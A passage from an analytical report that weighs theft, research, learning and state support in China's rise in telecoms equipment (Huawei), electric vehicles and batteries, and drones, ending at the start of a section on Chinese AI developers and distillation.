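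| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25.1% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 20.8% |

Huawei's research spending tripled in nine years and kept rising in 2021, when revenue fell by more than a quarter. At the end of 2024, about 113,000 people, more than half the staff, worked in research and development. As Cohen and Levinthal argued, a research department also helps a firm use other people's knowledge, so this spending doesn't rule out theft, only the idea that theft was a cheap replacement for research.

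Huawei's patents are weaker evidence than they seem. A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can build equipment that meets a technical standard without using it. Around 2022 the data company IPlytics credited Huawei with about 14 per cent of the patent families declared essential to 5G, the largest share of any company. But companies make these declarations themselves, and the standards bodies don't check them. Companies have good reason to declare doubtful patents, because a larger portfolio helps them in licence negotiations. Experts who examined samples generally found that many declared patents are not essential. A simple count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as a fundamental idea.

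Polar codes, a way of correcting errors in a radio signal, are a better example of what Huawei's researchers could do. Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Ankara, published the idea in 2009, so anyone could read it. Huawei's engineers spent years making it practical for mobile networks, and in 2016 the international standards group adopted it for the control signals in 5G. Huawei gained more from the idea than most companies because it had people who saw its value early and could develop it.

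The Chinese state helped pay for this growth. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal estimated that Huawei had received as much as $75 billion in state support. About $46 billion of that was loans, credit lines and other help from state lenders, and $25 billion was tax relief. Grants and cheap land made up the rest. Huawei called the report misleading and said that government grants over ten years were less than 0.3 per cent of its revenue.

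The two figures are compatible because Huawei's reply covered only grants. The newspaper's total combines money Huawei could keep with credit that somebody had to repay or that customers might never use. The support was therefore worth well below $75 billion but well above the grants alone. Cheap credit may have mattered most abroad, where it let phone companies in poorer countries buy Huawei's networks. That could explain part of Huawei's market share without any theft, but it can't explain why the equipment worked.

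### The sanctions test

In 2019 the US Commerce Department began restricting Huawei's access to American goods, software and technology, and in 2020 it extended the controls to certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology. The restrictions were in effect a test of Huawei's own abilities, because a company that could only repackage what foreigners supplied should then have declined.

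ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had already been through such a decline. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It recovered only after Washington lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine and other conditions.

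Huawei was hurt but survived. In 2021 revenue at its consumer business, which mostly sells phones, fell by half, partly because Huawei had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Sales to telecom operators fell by only 7 per cent. The damage was worst in products that needed the most advanced chips, which Huawei designed but paid the Taiwanese company TSMC to make. By 2025 total revenue had recovered to 880.9 billion yuan, Ganglani reports, about 1 per cent below the 2020 peak before adjusting for inflation.

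In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced the processor with a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had reached that level in 2018, so China was about five years behind. Huawei no longer depended on TSMC, but it still depended on foreign technology because SMIC used imported lithography machines. Huawei has since also become an important maker of AI chips.

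Huawei lost little market share in network equipment. The research firm Dell'Oro put its share of the world telecoms-equipment market at close to 30 per cent throughout 2019 to 2024, and in September 2026 Huawei was still the largest supplier of wireless gear. Some of that share is protected from foreign competition, because China's state-owned phone companies buy mostly Chinese equipment. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Ganglani that the sanctions had made Beijing "double down" on its support.

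Huawei withstood the sanctions, with help. But the sanctions tested its dependence on things it bought. They did not prevent spying, so a company that relied on stolen designs could have kept stealing them. Huawei's survival is therefore strong evidence against the view that it merely assembled foreign parts, but only weak evidence against the view that it relied on theft.

### When theft could have mattered

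Theft probably helped Huawei when it was far behind and mattered less as it took the lead. In 2002 it was selling cheaper versions of Cisco's routers. By 2012 it had passed Sweden's Ericsson to become the largest telecoms-equipment maker by revenue. When 5G arrived, no competitor had a finished system for it to copy. Although the T-Mobile episode took place in 2012 and 2013, it fits this account because it concerned phones, in which Huawei was still weak.

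The later part of this account is well supported. Huawei's research spending, its work on polar codes and its hold on the network market under sanctions all suggest that the company could develop its own technology. This is also a serious problem for the sceptics' warning that reliance on theft weakens innovation, because if Huawei stole as much as prosecutors say, the theft did not prevent it from leading its field.

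The evidence for the early part is much thinner. It rests on a few court cases, and their dates may reflect when Huawei had American partners who could catch it. The Next Web notes that the alleged conduct dates from when Huawei still supplied Western phone companies. So theft may have become less visible without becoming less common. The bonus scheme also began after Huawei had become the largest company in its industry.

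Small early gains could also have grown. A router that reached customers a year or two sooner in the early 2000s would have brought in money for research and taught Huawei's engineers what customers wanted, and no estimate of the antenna sales would include those benefits. If someone could compare the documents taken from Nortel with the equipment Huawei designed over the following decade, they could tell whether theft gave Huawei a real start or only a few shortcuts.

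## How did China come to lead in electric vehicles?

The roles of theft, research and state money are hard to separate at Huawei. They are easier to separate in electric vehicles, where China has overtaken every other country, because economists have measured several of the causes and there is little sign that stolen secrets helped the leading firms. Most statistics on electric vehicles include plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a rechargeable battery.

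### Ten years of growth

China already accounted for 37.7 per cent of the world's electric vehicle sales in 2015, with 207,382 sold, according to Gasgoo, a car-industry news service. Nash's *Chinese start-ups ‘leapfrog’ foreign competitors in EV segment* reports higher figures from the Chinese industry association, probably because they include buses and trucks. Few Chinese cars of any kind went abroad. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, foreign companies with Chinese factories led the export push that began in 2015.

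| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles made in China | 340,471 | 16.6 million |
| Electric vehicles exported from China | Very few | 2.6 million |
| BYD's sales of electric vehicles | 61,726 | 4.5 million |
| BYD's share of the world's car batteries | 14% | 16% |
| CATL's share of the world's car batteries | Outside the top ten | 39% |
| Panasonic's share of the world's car batteries | 40% | 4% |

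The 2025 output and export figures come from Gasgoo's *China's 2025 auto market hits new highs in both annual sales, output* and *China's auto sales reach 34.40 million in 2025*. BYD, based in Shenzhen, makes both cars and batteries. About half of its 2025 sales were fully electric cars, and The Nation Thailand's *BYD’s 2025 global sales top 4.55 million as EV volumes surpass Tesla* (2026) reports that it sold more of these than Tesla. BYD also sold more than a million vehicles outside China.

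CATL, based in Ningde, makes batteries for other companies' cars. SNE Research's *From Jan to Dec 2025, Global EV Battery Usage Posted 1,187GWh* lists Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen among CATL's customers. CATL does not appear in CleanTechnica's *Top EV Battery Producers (2015 vs 2014 Top 10 List)* (2016). Panasonic of Japan led that ranking, which left out buses and so understates China's position. Panasonic's batteries had almost ten times the total capacity in 2025 that they had in 2015, but the market had grown about a hundredfold.

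The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* reports that China made nearly three-quarters of the world's electric cars in 2025 and more than 80 per cent of the battery cells. Foreign companies' factories in China made some of those cars. Chinese carmakers supplied 60 per cent of the electric cars sold worldwide, according to the agency's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year*.

### What the subsidies bought

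Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has made the best-known estimate of Chinese government support. CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) puts it at $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023. Kennedy, in *China’s EV Sector*, breaks down an almost identical total:

| Type of support | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the 10 per cent sales tax | 117.6 | 51% |
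| Rebates for buyers | 65.7 | 28% |
| Research programmes | 25.0 | 11% |
| Government purchases of vehicles | 18.0 | 8% |
| Charging points and other infrastructure | 4.5 | 2% |

The sales-tax figure is the least certain. The Chinese tax authority reported much smaller exemptions for 2022 and 2023 than Kennedy calculated, and its figures would reduce the total to about $191 billion. But the estimate leaves out cheap land, electricity and credit, local governments' investments in carmakers, and subsidies to battery firms such as CATL, which reported $809 million in government subsidies in 2023. Kennedy considers the full estimate conservative.

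Nearly four-fifths of the counted support reduced what buyers paid, so carmakers had to win customers to benefit from it. The support created a large market when electric cars were expensive and few people wanted them. It is a weaker explanation for China's lead today, because support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, less than the $7,500 that American buyers could get for a qualifying car. Kennedy still considers the cumulative effect very important, and points out that China had about 200 electric-vehicle producers, very few of them profitable. Some of the low prices that foreign rivals compete against may therefore reflect losses rather than efficiency.

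Foreign carmakers' slowness to adopt electric cars also gave Chinese firms an opportunity. Mazzocco (2023) told a US congressional commission that many established companies had dismissed electric cars until recently, while Chinese firms saw a chance to overtake rivals that had built up intellectual property over decades. Much of that property concerned petrol engines and gearboxes, which a fully electric car does not need.

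### The approved-battery rule

From January 2016 to June 2019, an electric car qualified for China's subsidies only if its battery came from a producer on a government list, and every producer on the list was Chinese. Samsung and LG Chem were left off even though they had built battery plants in Xi'an and Nanjing.

*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of this rule. Before it took effect, cars with Chinese batteries cost more than similar cars with Japanese or Korean ones. The share of electric models in China that used Chinese batteries then rose from less than 70 per cent in 2016 to nearly 90 per cent in 2019. Outside China, the share rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020.

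Chinese buyers at first paid for the rule through higher car prices. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research summary from the Stanford University centre SCCEI, puts the loss to Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada at $7.64 billion. The rule worked for China partly because its battery firms still had a lot to learn from each extra year of production. Barwick and colleagues estimate that if China had introduced the rule five years later, the cost to buyers would have exceeded the gain to battery makers.

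### Learning by making batteries

The rule gave BYD and CATL practice in making batteries, which lowers the cost. Engineers have to adjust hundreds of settings together to produce cells, and tiny impurities can ruin a batch. The battery plant that Tesla and Panasonic opened in Nevada in 2017 at first scrapped 80 to 90 per cent of what it made and took years to cut that to 15 per cent, even though Panasonic was the world's leading maker of car batteries and had its own designs to work from. Anyone who stole those designs would have had no reason to expect less waste.

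Barwick and colleagues estimated how much this practice was worth, using electric-car sales in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery costs are commercial secrets, so they took the price of each car, subtracted their estimates of the carmaker's profit margin, the battery maker's margin and the cost of the rest of the car, and treated the remainder as the cost of the battery.

They then had to distinguish learning, in which a firm's costs fall because it has produced more, from the reverse, in which a firm sells more because its costs are already low. They did this using differences in government policy. Battery makers whose customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to their own efficiency, as did Chinese firms under the approved-battery rule. These firms' costs fell faster than their rivals', as they should have if practice lowers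 costs.

In the current version of the study, Barwick and colleagues find that costs fall by 9.2 per cent each time a firm doubles the total number of batteries it has ever made. After *n* doublings,

cost = starting cost × 0.908ⁿ

A firm whose total output grows from 1 million batteries to 64 million doubles that total six times, so experience alone would cut its costs by about 44 per cent. Across the industry, this learning accounted for 42 per cent of the fall in battery costs over the period. Industry-wide technological advances accounted for another 34 per cent. The rest came from economies of scale and changes in battery chemistry and material prices.

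These figures depend on assumptions about how carmakers and battery makers set prices. The January 2025 version put the learning rate at 7.5 per cent and learning's share of the fall at 35.5 per cent, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. That version also found that leading producers learned overwhelmingly from their own output, while small ones got more than half of their learning from other firms.

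Subsidies and learning made each other more effective. According to the Stanford summary, subsidies alone would have raised world sales of electric cars by 28 per cent over the period and learning alone by 95 per cent, but together they raised sales by 204 per cent. As with theft and absorptive capacity, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between subsidies and learning.

### What joint ventures taught

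American officials have often described China's joint-venture rules as forced technology transfer. A 1994 policy capped foreign ownership of a car factory at 50 per cent, and the local partner was always a state-owned company. If Chinese carmakers learned mainly from foreigners, these state-owned partners should have learned the most.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, tested this for 2001 to 2014. They used ratings from the market-research firm J.D. Power for nearly every car model made in China, covering breakdowns and drivers' opinions of features such as the engine and the interior. They compared what each car was relatively good at, because similar overall quality could mean only that the best foreign and Chinese firms had chosen each other as partners. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese company Brilliance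 made cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with FAW made cars that used little fuel. If knowledge had spread through ownership, Brilliance's own cars should have been especially good on engines, and FAW's on fuel economy.

Bai and colleagues found that Chinese carmakers' own models tended to share the quality strengths of their joint ventures' models, but the effect was small. In their June 2024 draft, when a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did. The resemblance grew gradually. It also appeared among ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when few Chinese firms had strengths that could have influenced the choice of partner. In the published version, these spillovers contributed 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement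 in the Chinese partners' models, relative to those of Chinese firms without such ties.

Foreign companies may have taught China far more than the study's estimate of 8.3 per cent, which covers only the extra benefit of being a partner and excludes any knowledge that spread to the whole industry. Chinese cars improved greatly over the period, with breakdowns falling by more than 75 per cent. An earlier draft, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), traced much of the partners' advantage to workers who changed employers and to shared parts suppliers, both of which can also help firms without a foreign partner.

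The study ends before the boom in electric cars, which the state-owned partners did not lead. Kennedy credits private companies such as BYD, Geely, NIO and XPeng. Bai and colleagues class BYD as having no joint-venture affiliation, although it had a small electric-car venture with Daimler. The wider industry has also kept improving. According to J.D. Power's *Chinese Domestic Brands Prevail in Initial Quality Study for the First Time* (2026), in June 2026 Chinese brands had fewer early faults than foreign ones for the first time. They had 218 problems per 100 vehicles, against 219 for foreign premium brands and 224 for foreign mass-market brands. The lead over the premium brands is tiny, but in 2001 Chinese models broke down 65 per cent more often than joint-venture models.

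### Licences, customers and Tesla

CATL learned from foreigners in other lawful ways. Its founder, Robin Zeng, had earlier helped start ATL, a maker of batteries for small electronics, which licensed a battery design from Bell Labs in the United States. The licensed batteries swelled after repeated charging, and ATL's engineers had to fix the problem themselves. Later, BMW's joint venture with Brilliance became one of CATL's first important customers, and BMW's engineers taught CATL what a carmaker expects by giving it detailed requirements.

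China let Tesla own its Shanghai factory without a local partner, and the factory began producing cars in late 2019. Tesla bought more and more of its parts in China, and in 2020 it began using CATL batteries in cars built there. Suppliers could then sell Tesla's competitors what they had learned. For example, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong company LK built the giant presses Tesla used to cast a large section of a car's body in one piece, and LK then sold similar machines to Chinese carmakers.

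The factory also accounted for many of China's early electric-car exports. Tesla's shipments from China seem to have displaced its American ones, since US exports of electric vehicles to the European Union fell from $4.1 billion in 2019 to $538 million in 2022 before partly recovering, according to the US International Trade Commission. Chinese companies made fewer than two in five of the Chinese-built electric cars sold abroad in 2021, but four in five by 2025.

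Nobody has measured Tesla's effect on its Chinese rivals as carefully as Bai and colleagues measured the effect of joint ventures. BYD and CATL were established before Tesla came to Shanghai, so Tesla's arrival can't explain their origins, though it may well have helped their suppliers develop faster.

### The Apple and Tesla cases

American prosecutors have brought several cases over stolen car technology. One was against Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's secret project to build a self-driving car. In 2018 he told Apple that he planned to work for XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. He had downloaded confidential files and taken circuit boards and a computer server from Apple's laboratory. The FBI arrested him at San Jose airport before his flight to China, and he pleaded guilty in 2022.

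Prosecutors have charged two other former Apple engineers. They accused Jizhong Chen in 2019 of taking thousands of files while applying for a job at a Chinese self-driving company. In 2023 they accused Weibao Wang, who had already left for China, of taking source code. Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, who had copied its driver-assistance source code to a personal account before joining XPeng. Cao denied passing it on, XPeng denied receiving it, and Tesla and Cao settled in 2021.

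None of these cases has publicly linked the stolen material to a car on sale. They also concern self-driving technology, not the batteries and low costs that gave China its lead. Apple's project would have been an unlikely source of commercial advantage, since Apple abandoned it in 2024 without selling a car. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released its first electric car a few weeks later.

The theft of Tesla's battery-making technology did lead to a product. Klaus Pflugbeil, who lived in China, had worked for a Canadian company that made battery assembly equipment and was later bought by Tesla. He and a partner who had also worked there set up a business in China that used the company's secrets and advertised itself as an alternative supplier of the same kind of equipment. Pflugbeil pleaded guilty in 2024, and a New York court gave him a two-year sentence. The founders brought experience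 as well as documents, which fits the sceptics' view that experience makes stolen files usable. No public evidence shows that BYD or CATL owed their success to this equipment, and CATL was already the world's largest maker of car batteries when the business started.

American court records are a poor guide to the most valuable thefts in this industry, because in 2015 the battery makers with technology worth stealing were mainly Japanese and Korean. A theft from Panasonic or LG Chem would not normally reach an American court.

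### Strong evidence for learning, weak evidence about theft

Electric vehicles are the clearest evidence that China could reach the frontier through investment and learning. The government created demand and reserved much of it for Chinese battery makers, whose costs fell as they gained experience. Each step is visible in prices or output, and together they can explain China's lead without assuming a large hidden contribution from theft.

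China's success in electric vehicles is also strong evidence against the claim that it would stay behind at the top end, at least in civilian industry. CATL's battery sales to BMW and Mercedes-Benz are hard to attribute to Chinese protection. The Gillis' forecast is unaffected because it was about weapons.

There was much less to steal in the design of electric cars than in that of a stealth fighter, so China's success in electric cars is not evidence that theft yields little. No foreign company had decades of experience in mass-producing them, and Tesla had promised in 2014 not to sue anyone who used its patents in good faith. American researchers had published the basic science of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries in the 1990s. These contain no nickel or cobalt, so they are cheaper than the main alternatives, and Chinese carmakers adopted them early. When A123, an American maker of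 LFP batteries, went bankrupt, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought it.

Panasonic and its Korean rivals were ahead in batteries in 2015, so there was more to steal. If Chinese firms took their secrets, they might have avoided some early trial and error. But the learning studies suggest that much of a leading producer's advantage came from running its own factories. That supports the friction argument for batteries. It also shows that a country with enough customers can overcome the friction within a few years.

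### Western firms as the learners

Foreign carmakers now pay for Chinese technology. In 2023 Ford said it would build and own a battery plant in Michigan that would use technology licensed from CATL. Volkswagen, which had formed one of China's first car joint ventures in 1984, agreed in 2023 to invest about $700 million in XPeng and develop two electric cars with it for the Chinese market. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, bought about a fifth of the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor and set up a venture to build and sell Leapmotor's cars outside China.

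Politics limits these deals in the United States. The US government has designated CATL a Chinese military company, which The Wire China (2026) calls a major obstacle to its entry into the American car market. Some American executives are still interested in joint ventures, which China once imposed on them. In February 2026 Autoline, a car-industry programme, reported that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had advised President Trump on joint ventures with Chinese carmakers in the United States.

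China has begun to guard its own know-how. In July 2025 it restricted exports of technology for processing lithium and for making the cathode material in LFP batteries. Chinese companies now need a government licence to transfer this technology abroad, whether they sell it, contribute it to a foreign factory or share it through technical cooperation. The rules therefore cover engineers who train a foreign partner as well as documents, which suggests that Beijing also thinks much of the technology's value lies in what experienced people can teach.

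## Did China copy its drones or invent them?

China makes camera drones that sell for a few hundred dollars, armed drones that look like American ones, and stealthy drones meant to fly beside fighter jets. All three date from the same decades but differ greatly in complexity, so comparing them is a rough test of whether complexity makes copying slow.

### From a student project to the Phantom

DJI, the Shenzhen company that dominates the market for small drones, began at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Its founder, Frank Wang, built a flight-control system for a model helicopter as a final-year project in 2005. InvestHK (2015), the Hong Kong government's investment agency, reports that the prototype unexpectedly brought in a commercial order. Wang founded DJI with two other students in 2006. In HKUST's profile *Frank WANG*, he recalls that his supervisor, the robotics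 researcher Li Zexiang, let him pursue his interest in flying machines and sent other students to work for the company. Li became DJI's chairman, according to HKUST.

DJI first sold parts such as autopilots, according to the South China Morning Post's *The story of drone pioneer DJI*. A quadcopter, which has four rotors, would tumble without constant correction, so its autopilot reads motion sensors and adjusts each motor's speed many times a second. DJI launched its first important controller, the XP 3.1, in 2009. In 2013 it brought out the Phantom, a complete aircraft, so buyers no longer needed to know how to build one. The Phantom 2 Vision followed later that year with a built-in camera.

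Most of the other parts in a small drone were already cheap. Phone makers had driven down the price of motion sensors, satellite-navigation chips, cameras and batteries, and Shenzhen was full of companies that made or traded them. DJI could try a new combination of parts quickly, and a crash during testing cost it little.

By 2015 DJI had about 70 per cent of a $2 billion consumer drone market, according to Fortune (2015). Its revenue grew from $500 million in 2014 to 18 billion yuan, about $2.7 billion, in 2017. The business school CKGSB estimates that DJI still has over 70 per cent of the world consumer market. These figures are industry estimates, but they suggest that DJI has kept most of the market for a decade.

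### How 3D Robotics lost

DJI's main American rival was 3D Robotics (3DR) of Berkeley, California, run by Chris Anderson. 3DR built its business on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, so a competitor could learn a good deal about autopilots from it without stealing anything.

3DR introduced the Solo in April 2015, at about the same time as DJI's Phantom 3. Xconomy's *Layoffs Reflect New Turbulence at High-Flying 3D Robotics* (2016) explains that the Solo came without a gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a camera level. Adding one for $400 raised the price to $1,400, well above that of a similarly equipped Phantom. Sales faltered and unsold drones piled up. 3DR then turned to business customers, and Fortune (2016) reports that it planned to equip the Solo to map construction sites in 3D.

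Anderson did not blame theft. In Stanford eCorner's *How Quickly Fortunes Turn* (2018), he said DJI "just did what we did, but did it better", and recalled that the price of a consumer drone fell from $1,300 to $500 in nine months. A defeated competitor has a strong reason to speak up if he suspects his designs were stolen, so Anderson's account is good evidence that DJI won on cost and speed.

Another American start-up, Lily Robotics, shut down in January 2017. San Francisco's district attorney sued it over a promotional video for its camera drone, alleging that some of the footage came from competing devices. According to Fortune (2017), one of these was DJI's Inspire.

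### Who has accused whom?

Foreign companies have accused DJI of infringing patents, which is different from stealing secrets. Patents are published, so a company can infringe one without taking anything hidden. In April 2023 a Texas jury found that DJI had wilfully infringed two patents belonging to Textron, the owner of the helicopter maker Bell, and awarded $278.9 million, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The finding of wilfulness suggests that the jurors did not think DJI had arrived at the inventions innocently. The companies later agreed to dismiss the case (Lidgett, 2024, *Textron, DJI End Texas Drone Patent Case After $279M Verdict*).

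Autel Robotics, a rival drone maker, had less success. A judge at the US International Trade Commission found in 2020 that DJI had infringed one of three Autel patents. But the US patent office then found the disputed claims in all three unpatentable, according to USITC (2021). The commission ordered an import ban anyway but suspended it while the courts reviewed the patent, as R Street Institute's *Is the ITC Finally Going to Stop Enforcing Invalidated Patents?* explains.

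DJI has also been a victim. In 2017 one of its engineers posted code for its agricultural drones on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. *Engineer Jailed for Leaking Drone Giant DJI's Code Online* (Mo, 2019) reports that a Chinese court jailed the engineer for six months and that prosecutors put DJI's loss at 1.16 million yuan, less than $175,000. Nobody has shown that a competitor used the code, so the small figure does not mean that it was worthless.

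DJI is now more worried about engineers who leave. In March 2026 it sued Insta360, a Chinese camera maker that had begun to sell drones, over the ownership of six patents. Caixin's *DJI Sues Insta360 as Rivalry Escalates From Products to Patents* (2026) reports that several DJI employees had applied for closely related patents soon after joining Insta360. Under Chinese rules, an invention that someone makes within a year of leaving a company can belong to that company if it relates to their former duties, according to Asia IP. Insta360's founder, Liu Jingkang, rejected DJI's claim. In June the companies sued each other in American courts, over six DJI patents and five Insta360 patents, according to Gangwar's *Insta360 responds to DJI's suit by suing it back* (2026).

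US restrictions on DJI are based on security concerns, not on an accusation of theft. In December 2025 the United States barred new foreign-made drone models from its market. AgFunderNews' *DJI* quotes a court filing in which the company estimated that the decision could cost it about $1.56 billion. The Pentagon also lists DJI as a Chinese military company, and Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that an appeals court has ordered a new review of that label. DJI's data practices may deserve suspicion, but they are not evidence of where its technology came from.

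### Drones that look like the Predator

The case for copying is stronger for China's larger armed drones. The best known are the Wing Loong series, made by AVIC, and the CH or Rainbow series, made by the state space company CASC. They resemble the American Predator and its bigger successor, the Reaper, which also have long, thin wings, a bulging nose, a slanted tail and a rear propeller.

Each of these features has a practical purpose. Thin wings help an aircraft stay up for a day or more, the nose houses a satellite dish, and a propeller at the back leaves the cameras a clear view. Chinese designers had certainly seen photographs of the Predator, which first flew in 1994, thirteen years before the Wing Loong. They may have copied its layout from those photographs alone, which would be imitation but not theft.

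The Chinese drones resemble the American ones less closely in performance. The CH-4 looks much like the Reaper, but its piston engine is far weaker than the Reaper's 900-horsepower turboprop. Warrior Maven reports that Chinese export drones are thought to have a lower ceiling and less robust command links than the Reaper. A low ceiling exposes a drone to fire from the ground, which may help explain why forces in Libya and Yemen shot down several Wing Loongs. Drones need a satellite link to operate beyond the horizon, where ordinary radio control stops working. American drones also have a reputation for better sensors and weapons, according to The National Interest's *You Get What You Pay for with China's CH-4 Drones*.

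A CH-4B costs about $4 million, perhaps a quarter of the price of a Reaper or less, but the CH-4 is a much smaller aircraft, with little more than a quarter of the Reaper's maximum take-off weight. The price difference therefore gives almost no evidence about whether copying made development cheaper.

China has nevertheless sold these drones widely. Janes counted at least 14 countries that had ordered or received Chinese armed drones of this class by 2020. *Wings Along the BRI* (Alden, Krol and colleagues, 2020) lists 70 drones for Saudi Arabia, 60 for Egypt and 25 for Pakistan. Osborne reported in Aviation Week that Serbia had become the first European country to order Wing Loongs. Many customers had little choice, because the United States was reluctant to sell armed drones even to its allies in the Middle East. Jordan bought CH-4s but kept asking the United States for American drones,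 and Osborne reported that it later put its whole CH-4 fleet up for sale.

The accident record is too patchy for a firm comparison. The EurAsian Times' *BIG SETBACK* lists several crashes in Algeria between 2013 and 2020, but the article is openly hostile to the Chinese drones. Drone Wars UK keeps a database of crashes of large military drones and warns that the list is almost certainly incomplete. Even with a complete list, a fair comparison would also need the hours flown, because a fleet that flies more will usually crash more.

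### What hackers are known to have sought

There is good evidence that hackers linked to China wanted drone technology. According to Security Affairs, the American security firm FireEye recorded 261 attacks on its clients in a 2012 hacking campaign, 123 of them against drone makers. Threatpost's *Comment Crew Malware is After Drone Technology* reports that FireEye blamed Comment Crew, a group that many analysts tie to the Chinese government.

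FireEye's count shows what the hackers were looking for, but not which files they got or whether any drone designer received them. The attacks came too late to explain the basic design of the Wing Loong, which had been flying since 2007. Stolen files could have helped with later versions, especially their software and data links, and an earlier theft could have helped with the first. But no public evidence connects a particular stolen file to a particular Chinese drone, so the popular belief that the Wing Loong's design was stolen from the Predator rests mostly on how it looks.

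### The Gillis and the CH-7

In November 2018 CASC showed a full-size model of a stealth drone, the CH-7, at the Zhuhai air show. It looked like the X-47B, an American drone that had landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. Some commentators concluded that China had overtaken the United States or soon would. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argued that a model could not show either.

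Their first reason was that the most important parts of a modern aircraft, its sensors and software, do not appear in photographs. They cited trouble with the J-20's flight-control software and some of its infrared sensors. They also pointed out that an autonomous drone needs much more software than a piloted fighter.

The brothers also thought that finding faults would take years. They gave 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as an example of a relatively low but still troublesome error rate. At that rate, a program as long as the F-35's, which has 5.6 million lines, would contain about 33,000 defects. A thief who copied the finished code would avoid many of them, but would still have to adapt the code to a different aircraft with different sensors. The Gillis doubted that theft could supply the know-how for this, and quoted the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors, who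 wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Iran's experience supports their view. It captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone and claimed to have copied it, but the copy it displayed had no landing gear.

Finally, they argued that a working CH-7 would add little to China's power, because a stealth drone depends on a network of other aircraft, ships, satellites and skilled staff. They wrote that a network performs only as well as its weakest part. This claim seems too strong, since a drone that flies farther or carries a better sensor can make up for some weaknesses elsewhere, but it is still a useful warning against judging an air force by one aircraft.

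### Is the GJ-11 in service?

Another drone, the GJ-11, is the best test of the Gillis' scepticism. This tailless combat aircraft, once known as Sharp Sword, first flew in 2013, and its makers later made it stealthier. In September 2025 it led the drones in a military parade in Beijing, and Liu Zhen of the South China Morning Post described it as in service. The number 21 on its fuselage pointed to a naval version, the GJ-21. Janes thought China appeared to be confirming that specialised air force and navy units had adopted the drones on show.

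TWZ's *China’s Stealth Sharp Sword Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles Deployed To Operational Airbase* reported GJ-11s at an air base in Tibet, near the Indian border. The base's high altitude also makes it useful for testing. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 and an electronic-warfare aircraft, the first official film of them in formation. The Defense Post's *China’s GJ-11 Combat Drone Flies With J-20, Hints at Manned-Unmanned Ops* concluded that the drone was "at least in advanced testing, if not in limited service". That reading is sensible because aircraft can fly in formation without sharing data. In May, The Aviationist (2026) published a photograph of the naval version with a launch bar for a carrier's catapult, so China evidently means to fly it from ships.

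NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, judged it "highly likely" that another stealth drone, a new type shown in China's 2025 parade, was entering mass production. It based this partly on China's statement that the parade included only equipment in active service, which is weaker evidence than a count of aircraft at bases.

The Gillis were right that a model at an air show did not mean an operational drone was close. The GJ-11 had been flying for five years when they wrote, and it took about seven more to reach what may be limited service. But their wider doubt that China had closed the gap looks weaker now. The United States has not announced a comparable stealth combat drone in service, though it may have secret ones. This is partly by choice, since the US Navy ordered a tanker drone instead of turning the X-47B into a combat aircraft. So even if China is the first to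 put such a drone into service, its technology may not be better.

### Why small drones were easier

A small drone is modular. Its parts connect in simple ways, so a maker can change one without redesigning the others. DJI, for example, could fit a better camera without redesigning the motors. In a stealth drone, moving an air intake can change the radar echo, the flow of air to the engine and the software that keeps the aircraft steady. China's record fits the Gillis' theory well. It led the world in small drones within a few years of the Phantom's release, while its Predator-like drones came more than a decade after the original and still performed worse.

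DJI's drones and the GJ-11 differed in more than complexity. DJI entered a field with no established leader, where much of the knowledge was open, and it had millions of potential customers. The makers of the GJ-11 had one customer and were following American work that was largely secret. DJI's success shows that China could lead without theft but, as with electric cars, it is not evidence that theft is useless.

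A simple drone can also be an important weapon. Both armies in Ukraine have used DJI's camera drones to find targets and drop grenades, although DJI did not design them for war. This supports Horowitz's warning that military technology would become easier to acquire as armies came to rely on civilian products. The Gillis' theory may explain who can build a stealth drone, but it explains little about a war in which cheap drones do much of the damage.

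## What have Chinese AI developers gained from American models and secrets?

Chinese AI developers are better placed to learn from American technology than the engineers who built the GJ-11, who could not test-fly an American stealth drone. American companies sell access to their best public models, and anyone who gets an account can put questions to them. The answers can then help to train a Chinese model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is central to the argument over how China came so close to the frontier in AI.

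### The size of the gap

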